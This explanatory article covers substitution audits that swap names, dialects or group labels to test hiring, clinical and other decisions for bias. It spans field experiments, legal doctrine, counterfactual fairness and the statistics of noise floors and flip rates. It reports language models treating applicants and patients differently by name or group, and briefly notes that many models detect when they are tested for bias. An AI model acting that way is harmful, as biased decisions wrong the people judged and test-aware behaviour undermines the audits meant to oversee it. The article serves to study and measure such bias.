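# Swapping names, dialects and group labels to test AI decisions and moral judgements for bias

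## How a substitution audit works

A substitution audit tests for bias in a system that makes or advises on decisions about people. The auditor prepares two inputs that differ only in a signal of a person's group, such as the name on a résumé, gives both to the system and compares the outputs. Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination by employers and landlords. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can read a job application or a patient's history and return a recommendation.

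A substitution audit might compare two résumés for the same clerical job that list the same school, employers and dates and differ only in the name, Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. Suppose a language model told to act as a hiring manager answers "yes" to Emily and "no" to Lakisha. The name may have changed the answer, or the answer may have varied by chance, since these systems can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing many more pairs. Even if the name changed the answer, the reason might be race, social class or age, since a first name can suggest all three. The pair also doesn't show which answer was right. A "yes" to both women would have shown only that these two names made no difference to this résumé.

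The two résumés are a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the group signal. The cue is whatever carries that signal, here the name.

### Field experiments on employers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés from invented applicants, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Using résumés avoided two problems with earlier studies, in which researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interviews. No two people match in everything an employer might notice, and the actors knew what the study was about.

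The economists took their names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, picking those most distinctive of one race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which the birth records marked as distinctively Black but many people did not hear that way. Each advertisement typically got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one from each pair was randomly given a Black-sounding name. The four résumés all differed, because an employer would have spotted a duplicate. The comparison works because, across advertisements, the same résumé went out sometimes under a white-sounding name and sometimes under a Black-sounding one.

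Applicants with white-sounding names got callbacks for 9.65 percent of their applications, or about one in 10, and applicants with Black-sounding names for 6.45 percent, or about one in 15, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names. The difference looks smaller when counted by advertisement, since 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always because they called nobody. Of all employers, 8.4 percent favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favoured the Black-sounding ones.

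Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks rather than job offers, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with racially distinctive names do not represent all Black Americans.

Nearly two decades later, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported the same kind of experiment on 108 of the largest companies in the United States. The researchers sent 83,643 applications for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each job in a different county. A job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Schools, work histories, ages and page layouts varied at random and independently of the name, so the two applications in a pair were again comparable on average but not identical. The researchers left a day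 or two between pairs to avoid detection.

Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 points. The gap was 9 percent of the Black contact rate, compared with 50 percent in the older study. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the studies, because the overall contact rate was nearly three times as high in the later one. The sample was also large enough for Kline and colleagues to examine individual companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, which hid the fact that some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

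### The steps of an audit

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen language models in the role of employer. Their audit procedure is one of the simplest, and other researchers have varied every step of it.

An auditor first chooses the decision to test and the form of the model's answer. Gao and colleagues chose the phone screen, for which the model read a job posting and one candidate's profile and answered only yes or no. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked the model for a score from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). Both studies used a single-profile format, in which the model judges one person at a time.

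In a side-by-side format, several people appear in one prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had models rank four candidates in order of priority, with ties allowed. In an allocation task, the model divides something scarce. For example, in Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), people asking for financial aid compete for priority and for a share of limited money. A forced choice requires the model to pick one person. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, review earlier audits, including one in which models played physicians who had to choose one patient to save.

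Free text is harder to assess because someone has to decide what counts as a less favourable description. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses nearly a million résumé summaries that models wrote under systematically varied names. Some hiring software gives no written answer. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested a system that turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely the two lists align.

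The auditor also needs cases. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the real résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Young and Matthews drafted six acute-pain cases with the help of a language model and added 50 that clinicians had written for an earlier study. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write 100 base résumés and then variants with one change each, arguing that handmade pairs cannot keep up with how often firms retrain their software. They also warn that a model rewriting a résumé to change the person's age or sex may unintentionally make the person sound better or worse qualified, and the audit would then measure the effect of that difference as well. To avoid this, they had the qualifications written first and the group signal added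 in a separate step, with instructions not to change the qualifications.

The auditor then chooses a cue to signal the group. Many hiring audits use names, with several per group so that the peculiarities of one name are not mistaken for an effect of race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran used forty names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The most direct alternative is a label that states the group. Young and Matthews ran their pain cases both ways, once with the patient's race and sex stated and once with only a name.

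Kline and colleagues used pronouns as another cue, printing "they/them" under some of their applicants' names. They also listed membership of a high school LGBTQ club for some applicants and a political or academic club for others, to separate the effect of the group from the effect of listing any club. Bertrand and Mullainathan had considered using affiliations to signal race but decided against it because they thought membership of a minority organisation might convey more than race. A dialect cue puts the same content into two varieties of English without stating the group. Young and Matthews cite evidence that models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone.

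An auditor can easily produce every version of a case they wrote themselves, but a real case takes much more work because a real application mentions its author's group in many places. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles such as "Mrs.", references to a husband or wife, and colleges, since a women's college or a historically Black one would indicate the applicant's gender or race. They then gave each of the 801 applications eight new identities, each with a matching name, title and pronouns and a college drawn at random from three large Texas universities, which produced 6,408 applications. Before looking at any scores, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Without such a check, an unchanged score might mean only that the model had not detected the cue.

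Every version then goes to the model with the same instructions and settings. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. Young and Matthews allowed some randomness but compared two patients only when the case and the seed, the number that starts the random draws, were the same.

What remains is to compare the answers within pairs, and here the numbers for one of the fourteen models make a good worked example. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of profiles. In 953 pairs it said yes to the white name and no to the Black one. In 443 pairs it did the reverse. In all the others it gave both the same answer. Two measures follow:

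- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes with the cue: (953 + 443) / 24,024, or 5.8 percent.
- The paired gap is the difference in favourable outcomes between the two versions, averaged over all pairs: (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

Only the 1,396 pairs that flipped can show whether the model leans in one direction. If it had no leaning, about 698 should flip each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, measures the departure from an even split. It computes (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. The result here is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

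If the flips had split 698 to 698, the paired gap would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 5.8 percent. *Bias in the Tails* calls this pattern "symmetric instability", meaning that identical content gets a different evaluation depending on the name, but no group comes out consistently ahead. An individual applicant might still object to it, but a test that looks only for an advantage to one group won't detect it.

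### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and swapping names tests only for the first. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group. Disparate impact means applying one rule to everybody when its results differ between groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, writes in a manual that it prohibits discrimination "by motivation or impact".

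Kline and colleagues illustrate disparate treatment and disparate impact with lawsuits brought by the EEOC. Staff at two stores of an adult retail chain told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, a clear case of disparate treatment. A trucking company made all applicants take a physical abilities test, which the EEOC alleged had a disparate impact on women. The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black workers challenged a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court held the requirements discriminatory, even without proof of intent, because they disproportionately excluded Black workers and were unrelated to job performance.

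A substitution audit tests for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. It can miss disparate impact, where a rule applied equally to everyone excludes more people from one group. Suppose a screening model rejected everyone without a diploma, as Duke Power did. Both résumés in a test pair list the same schooling, so both would pass or both would fail. The audit would find no difference between them, however many Black applicants the rule excluded.

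To detect disparate impact, an auditor has to compare how groups fare in a pool of real applicants. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under an EEOC rule of thumb, a ratio of 80 percent or less is cause for concern. Gaebler and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their Texas teachers before they swapped any names. The model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones if only a score of 5 counted as selection, but it favoured white applicants if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and they could not show whether the model was biased or the groups in this pool differed in their qualifications. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers also ran a substitution audit.

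The legal standing of the two concepts has recently diverged. Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to make disparate impact enforcement a low priority. But the order cannot amend Title VII, and the law firm Taft, in *Executive Order 14281*, advises employers that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under that statute and under state laws.

### Why software is both easier and harder to audit than an employer

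Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out résumés for about ten months, limited mainly by the number of new vacancies each week. An auditor testing a model can collect as many answers as the budget allows. The auditor can also change only the cue and keep every other word the same, because a model that receives the two versions in separate requests carries nothing over from one to the other. A human recruiter who has just read Emily's résumé will recognise it when it comes back with Lakisha's name on it, so the field experiments had to vary the résumés, and the later one also had to space out the pairs.

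A language model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same, they can depend on how the instructions are worded, and many models detect when they are being tested for bias. The employers in Boston and Chicago were filling real vacancies and did not know that anyone was watching, whereas most audits of language models test an imitation of a hiring process. Gaebler and colleagues built a plausible screening tool and audited that because, as far as they knew, the Texas school district used no algorithm to evaluate its applicants. An employer who gives the same model different instructions, or asks it for a ranking where the auditor asked for a score, is using a different system, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a clean result in one format does not guarantee a clean result in another.

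## What a swapped name or label can show in principle

Even in a single format, an AI that gives the same answer when the name changes may still be biased. A person's group can affect their schooling, address and work history, and swapping only the name doesn't test how the AI responds to differences in those.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. To make this precise they start from a causal model, a set of equations stating how some facts about a person bring about others. The model contains the protected attribute A, such as race, the person's other observable features X, and background factors U that nothing else in the model causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

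P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Ŷ(A←a′) stands for the prediction this person would have received as a member of group a′. Computing it takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's likely background factors from what is known about them, sets the group to a′, and works forward through the equations to find what the person's other features would then have been and what the predictor would have made of them.

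An audit leaves out that final step. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the group does not cause. If race affects where people grow up, and that affects which school they attend, the school changes too. Summaries of the definition sometimes lose this point. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan decision that would be the same for an applicant of another race, "provided all other attributes remain constant". That describes the auditor's swap, which tests only whether changing a piece of text changes the output.

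An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how much the two tests can differ. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group, even though it never uses race. In a linear model, the insurer can set the fair price by using colour and race together, because knowing a driver's race lets it discount the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

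In an invented example, a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to the group. A group member with an aggression of 2 then has a preference of 3, and the fair formula subtracts the 1 to set a price of 2. Outside the group, the same driver would have had a preference of 2 and paid the same price. But if an auditor changes only the race on the form and leaves the preference at 3, the fair formula no longer subtracts the 1, and the price rises from 2 to 3. The fair formula therefore fails a substitution audit, while the unfair formula passes because it uses colour alone, which the auditor hasn't changed.

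Counterfactual fairness is hard to test because it requires causal equations, which Kusner and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. Researchers have not agreed on equations for how race shapes a work history, for example. Swapping a name is appealing largely because it doesn't require any.

The analyst also has to choose which alternative world to compare with, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger (2021) discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. The employee would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests sex discrimination. But if that alternative is described as a woman in a heterosexual marriage, the same comparison seems to be about sexual orientation. An auditor who changes "he" to "she" in a file that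 mentions a husband has to make the same choice. Gaebler and colleagues avoided it by removing mentions of spouses from their applications.

### A filter that passes the audit

A name swap can miss a filter on work history just as it misses a diploma requirement. Suppose a screening model passes only applicants with an unbroken employment history. Two invented groups, Greens and Blues, each submit 100 applications, and 60 Greens and 40 Blues have unbroken histories. Swapping the names on all 200 files changes no decision, so the flip rate and the paired gap are both zero. Yet the impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 80 percent rule of thumb. Unbroken employment is a proxy here, a feature other than group membership that correlates with it.

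Counterfactual fairness can detect bias that the swap misses. Suppose the groups differ only because past employers laid off Blues first. If the 100 Blues had been Greens, 60 of them would have had unbroken work histories. So at least 20 Blues failed the filter because of their group, even though the filter never used group membership.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also selects every group at the same rate, which would make the impact ratio 1. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that equivalence. The name swap cannot detect the effect of the layoffs under either account.

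Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. They imagine a model that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of a person's group before making a recommendation. Such a model would pass the audit, but the applicant's group could still affect the assessment through the rest of the file. When the researchers removed those signs from their Texas applications, the impact ratios changed relatively little, and a simple statistical classifier could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately. For example, an applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, or an interview transcript may preserve a dialect. A model could infer a group from such details and penalise it, even while ignoring the name.

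### Whether race or sex works like a switch

Some critics object to the idea of changing a person's race "and nothing else". The title of Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper and a bank loan without collateral. Social scientists would say that the sketch isolates the effect of race, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that there is no such isolated effect to measure. She and most scholars in the debate hold that slavery, segregation and immigration law made the racial categories what they are, and that a name or skin colour is only a sign of the category.

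The sign also changes how people read everything around it. If an auditor lists the same high school diploma for a Black and a white applicant to make them equal, an employer may still read the two diplomas differently, knowing that segregation and official neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school invites other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no credential is neutral. Her example for sex is a man and a woman with the same résumé who wear identical skirts to job interviews, where only the man is breaking a convention.

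*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the same objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one causal link without changing the others. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and the gap vanished within departments. A causal analyst draws one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, then measures the direct effect of sex on admission with the department held fixed.

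Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in this society, so an analyst who removes it has changed the thing under study. They compare sex with Catholicism, arguing that papal authority and Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than results of a separate fact of being Catholic.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also view race as a social construction but draw a more practical conclusion. They treat race as a bundle of elements. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. A researcher cannot vary the whole bundle but can expose a decision-maker to a racial cue, or study how one element varies within a single racial group. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that an element keeps its effect once a researcher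 separates it from the others.

Defenders of audits reply that the auditor never changes anybody's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the effect of perceived traits instead of actual ones. A researcher can vary what a decision-maker perceives, and the perception occurs at a definite time, so the researcher can tell which facts about the person came before it. Weinberger prefers to speak of manipulating a signal, and compares race with the authenticity of a painting. The high price of originals is a social convention, and no experimenter can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works because such listings are normally reliable. Changing the name on a résumé works as a test of race for the same reason.

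Weinberger argues that Kohler-Hausmann conflates the question of what makes discrimination wrong with the question of how to find out whether it occurred. He agrees that swapping a name cannot explain why race deserves legal protection and freckles do not, but thinks it can still reveal that an employer treated two applicants differently.

He also concedes the method has limits. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the originals' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man than on a woman, so a fair comparison might require changing the smile as well, and then almost everything else. A résumé has few such signals compared with an interview transcript or a personal essay, which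 makes it one of the better cases for an audit.

The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Kohler-Hausmann calls audits important and valuable, and thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response. Weinberger accepts that choosing the signals takes knowledge of a society. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause at all. An auditor who withholds that judgement can still report that changing a name changed a decision, but the dispute matters when the auditor adds that the decision changed because of race.

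### A name that also signals class

Suppose a model rejects Lakisha because it associates her name with poverty, and would reject a white applicant whose name had the same association. The audit result is correct in that the name changed the answer. But if the name changed perceived race and class together, Greiner and Rubin's approach cannot by itself attribute the result to race. Weinberger admits that his own proposal cannot separate the two either.

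Building on Sen and Wasow's approach, an auditor could compare Black-sounding and white-sounding names that each vary in their class associations. If the racial gap disappeared between names with similar class associations, the auditor might conclude that class explained it. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, that would be premature, because if names common among Black Americans suggest poverty as a result of the country's racial history, removing that suggestion removes part of what race means there. The choice between these readings matters legally because Title VII protects race but does not list class.

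A model may associate a name with class without that association affecting its decisions, so an auditor has to test the decisions themselves. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Elite surnames tend to be rare, so the study included rare surnames without elite associations to check whether the models were responding to rarity instead of class. When forced to guess a person's university or school type from the surname alone, all eight models gave high-status answers a higher probability for elite surnames than for the other rare ones. Yet when the models scored otherwise identical applications, the difference between elite and common surnames met a preset standard for being negligible in five models, and the results for the other three were imprecise or borderline.

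### The problem of unseen quality

A gap can also appear when a name signals only race and the decision-maker thinks equally well of both groups on average. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this criticism of audits in the 1990s. As Kohler-Hausmann summarises Heckman's argument, one group may vary more than the other in qualities that the employer can see but the researcher cannot.

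Suppose that what a résumé leaves out, such as tact or reliability, follows a bell curve with the same average for Greens and Blues, but a standard deviation of 1 for Greens and 1.5 for Blues. Every applicant has the same résumé, and an employer accepts anyone whose total quality is above a fixed threshold.

| Position of the bar | Greens who clear it | Blues who clear it |
|---|---|---|
| One unit above the résumé's level | 16% | 25% |
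| One unit below the résumé's level | 84% | 75% |

The group whose unseen qualities vary more has more applicants with exceptionally good ones and more with exceptionally poor ones. It therefore does better when the bar is high and only the exceptionally good pass, and worse when the bar is low and only the exceptionally poor fail. An auditor would find a nine-point gap favouring Blues in demanding jobs and an equal gap favouring Greens in easy ones, although the employer applies the same standard to everybody.

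Written applications do not remove the problem, because an employer who cannot see these qualities may still have beliefs about them. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of clearing the high bar would invite every Blue and no Greens.

David Neumark, another economist, proposed a correction in 2012 that uses résumés of varying strength. Suppose an extra qualification is worth half a unit, which leaves the high bar half a unit away. The share of Greens who clear it rises from 16 to 31 percent, and the share of Blues from 25 to 37 percent. These increases show that the Greens have moved 0.5 of their standard deviation closer to the bar, and the Blues 0.33 of theirs. The ratio of those movements, 1.5, is the ratio of the Blues' spread to the Greens'. The researcher can then calculate what gap would remain if the spreads were equal. In this example, there would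 be none.

The correction assumes that the qualification is worth the same in both groups, and Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example gives a reason to doubt that. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé helped applicants with Black-sounding names less. This could be because unseen quality varied more among Black applicants, or because employers discounted their credentials. If the cause was wider variation, it probably raised callbacks for Black applicants, because callback rates below 11 percent suggest that employers set a high bar. Correcting for it would then make the estimated discrimination larger.

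An audit of a language model avoids part of this problem, because the invented applicant has no hidden tact or reliability and the model sees exactly the text that the auditor wrote. But the model may still infer unseen qualities from the name, and its training text could lead it to treat one group as less predictable. The gap between paired applicants could then favour one group for an easy job and the other for a demanding one, so an audit at a single level of difficulty would give a misleading general answer. The auditor can easily check this by varying the résumé's strength and the hiring bar over a wide range. If the model gives numerical scores, the auditor can also compare their spread as well as their average. Abdullah X cites *JobFair*, an earlier hiring audit that measured the two separately. An inference about how much a group varies might explain why the name changed the answer,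 but the model has still treated the applicant differently because of the name.

### Which differences are wrongful

Whether that treatment is wrong depends on the decision. A doctor considering pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain should take the patient's sex into account, and a model that gave the same answer regardless of sex would be making a mistake. It makes sense to require the same answer across groups only when group membership has no legitimate bearing on the right answer. Most people would say that race has no legitimate bearing on a job applicant's phone screen.

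One legal formula makes that the general rule. It comes from a court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), and the test is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal models Kusner and colleagues use, cites it to support his account of discrimination. The rule assumes that "everything else" is a fair basis for comparison. Someone who thinks the filter on unbroken employment wrongs the Blues will not accept that, at least if the gaps came from discriminatory layoffs and are a poor guide to how well the person would work. Other researchers trace the separate routes by which race affects an outcome and keep only those they consider fair, but they cannot determine by calculation which routes are fair.

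Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead trace the wrong of discrimination to how a trait affects people's standing in society. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination distinctive, because earlobes do not affect people's social standing. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and into other careers, the same rejection would become a different kind of act. This view explains why auditors test names that signal race and ignore most other differences between names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that it also needs a moral theory of which treatment is wrongful, but they do not supply one.

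These positions lead to different conclusions when a gap favours a disadvantaged group. Most of the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. Under the *Carson* formula, these gaps are as much a fault as gaps in the opposite direction would be.

Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar case, the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95 percent chance if it had treated him as African American. She accepts the figures for the sake of argument but says they do not settle whether Harvard wronged him. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard settled the legal question for such programmes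 but left the moral question open.

Counterfactual fairness can require different treatment of identical files, as the formula for red cars did. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* considers a university applicant whose record would have been at least as good had they belonged to a more advantaged group. A fair predictor takes account of both the record they have and the one they would have had. A critic may object that the applicant is still less likely to graduate as things stand, but the paper argues that institutions should not be fatalistic about such outcomes.

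This defence assumes that disadvantage weakened the applicant's record, that somebody can estimate by how much, and that this institution should make up the difference. A model that just adds a fraction of a point for a Black-sounding name has not estimated how much disadvantage affected that applicant's record. It gives the same bonus to the child of two surgeons as to someone whose school could not afford textbooks.

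## Separating a demographic effect from a model's own noise

Arguments about whether a gap is wrongful assume that changing the name changed the answer. A flip rate alone can't establish that, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Suppose 8 percent of decisions change when an auditor changes the name. If 8 percent also change when the auditor submits each file twice without changes, the name may have had no effect. That second figure is called the noise floor.

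### How often identical inputs get different answers

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of language models acting as clinicians. Each of sixteen invented cases went through triage, test ordering, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, with fixed test results arriving partway through. The researchers ran every case ten times without changing the patient's description, and recorded six yes-or-no actions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so sixteen cases and six actions gave 4,320 pairs of answers.

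On the main model, the two answers differed in 374 of those pairs, a noise floor of 8.7 percent. The rate varied a lot by action; it was 2.2 percent for escalation to intensive care and 17.9 percent for a caution about controlled substances. If an audit found a 15 percent flip rate for the controlled-substance caution, that would be below the noise floor for that action, though above the pooled 8.7 percent. The researchers gave the model no criteria for this caution, so a vague question may explain some of the instability. Most of the other decisions were stable, and all ten answers agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

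Across six models, the pooled floor ran from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models of known size, each with about four billion parameters, were at opposite ends of that range, so an auditor can't guess the floor from a model's size. Sixteen cases give only a rough estimate. An earlier run with four cases put the main model's floor at 13.6 percent.

Many auditors try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four models on their own computer, it eliminated the noise in three and cut the noise floor from 23.8 to 2.7 percent in the fourth. A model they reached through a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3 percent of pairs. Even at zero temperature, the probabilities of the possible next words can shift slightly, because rounding in the computation depends on which other requests the server is processing.

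Testing at temperature zero can also give misleading results for a model that is used at a higher temperature. At zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so a name that moves the chance of a "yes" from 49 to 51 percent changes the decision every time, while a name that moves it from 51 to 90 percent never does. An employer who runs the model at a higher temperature would see a tiny effect in the first case and a huge one in the second.

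Taking the majority of five answers helped less. It lowered the main model's floor from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, a reduction of 39 percent (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 64 percent). A few votes are enough to give a stable answer when the model nearly always decides a case the same way, but if the model answers yes half the time, the majority of five is also yes half the time. Voting also changes the system being tested, unless the hospital or employer using the model takes a vote too.

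Hiring audits face similar noise. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 unchanged CVs for eleven jobs seven times. On average, a single run left out 29.6 percent of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18.3 percent of those on Sol's. The researchers then added a line with a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin. Depending on the line, 24.5 to 50 percent of Luna's originally shortlisted candidates and 3.7 to 14.8 percent of Sol's dropped out. The swap figures are somewhat low by comparison, because only one candidate's score could change at a time, whereas all the scores could change in the reruns. Still, an auditor who saw only the dropouts after a swap could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the added line.

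Even when a model's noise floor is zero, a change in its decisions may not be a demographic effect. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a decision model, which returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. Its scores were identical in all seven runs, but adding a single line to a CV pushed 11.8 to 23.5 percent of shortlisted candidates off the shortlist, even when the line said "male" or "White". Much of the change came from the presence of an extra line, whatever it said. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that swapping the order of two answer options changed up to 72.6 percent of a model's choices.

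To catch this kind of sensitivity, Bellibatlu and colleagues added two control versions of each case in a pilot. One mentioned the patient's eye colour, an irrelevant detail. The other mentioned an invented nationality, because a model might react to any rare word. They would attribute a difference to demographics only to the extent that it exceeds the changes seen with both controls and with an exact repeat.

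### How little a real effect adds to the flip rate

Even with a well-measured noise floor, the flip rate is a poor detector of bias. Suppose a model says yes to the first version of a case with probability p and to the second with probability q, and the runs are independent. A flip happens when one answer is yes and the other is no:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the first version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two noise floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (q − p)². Therefore:

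flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

The demographic effect is q − p, and Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that it appears only as a square. In each row below, the second version raises the chance of a "yes" by ten percentage points.

| Chance of "yes", first and second version | Floor, first version | Floor, second version | Average floor | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
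| 0% and 10% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 70% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The flip rate exceeds the average noise floor by only 0.01 each time. With a two-point effect, the gap would be 0.0004, too small for any audit of ordinary size to detect. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore not evidence that the model is fair.

The table also shows why the auditor needs the floor for both versions. The effect is the same size in all three rows, but the flip rate is ten points above the first version's floor in the top row, equal to it in the middle row and two points below it in the bottom row.

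The formula doesn't hold if the auditor uses the same seed for both runs, as Young and Matthews did in their audit of pain treatment. A shared seed tends to make the two answers agree, which lowers the flip rate. Young and Matthews therefore also compared the noise floor with pairs run with different seeds.

Audits of several groups can also mistake noise for bias when they compare the range across all the groups with the difference between two runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared scores for six groups in *AgentFairBench*. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest group by the typical difference between two runs of the same input, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the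 average distances are about 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no disparity. The fair comparison for a six-group range is the range of six runs of one unchanged input.

### Testing the direction of the changes

A flip rate counts changes without regard to which group they favoured, and that is where most of the evidence is. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs. In 50 of them the model says yes to the white name and no to the Black one, and in 30 it does the reverse. The flip rate is 8 percent and the paired gap is 2 points. If the noise floor is also about 8 percent, the flip rate gives no sign of bias. McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of changes in each direction, does:

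(|50 − 30| − 1)² / (50 + 30) = 361 / 80 ≈ 4.5

This is above 3.84, so the lean towards white names is significant at the 5 percent level. Some versions of the test leave out the subtraction of 1, a correction for small counts, and give 5.0. The exact version treats each change as a fair coin toss, which gives a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 a probability of about 3 percent.

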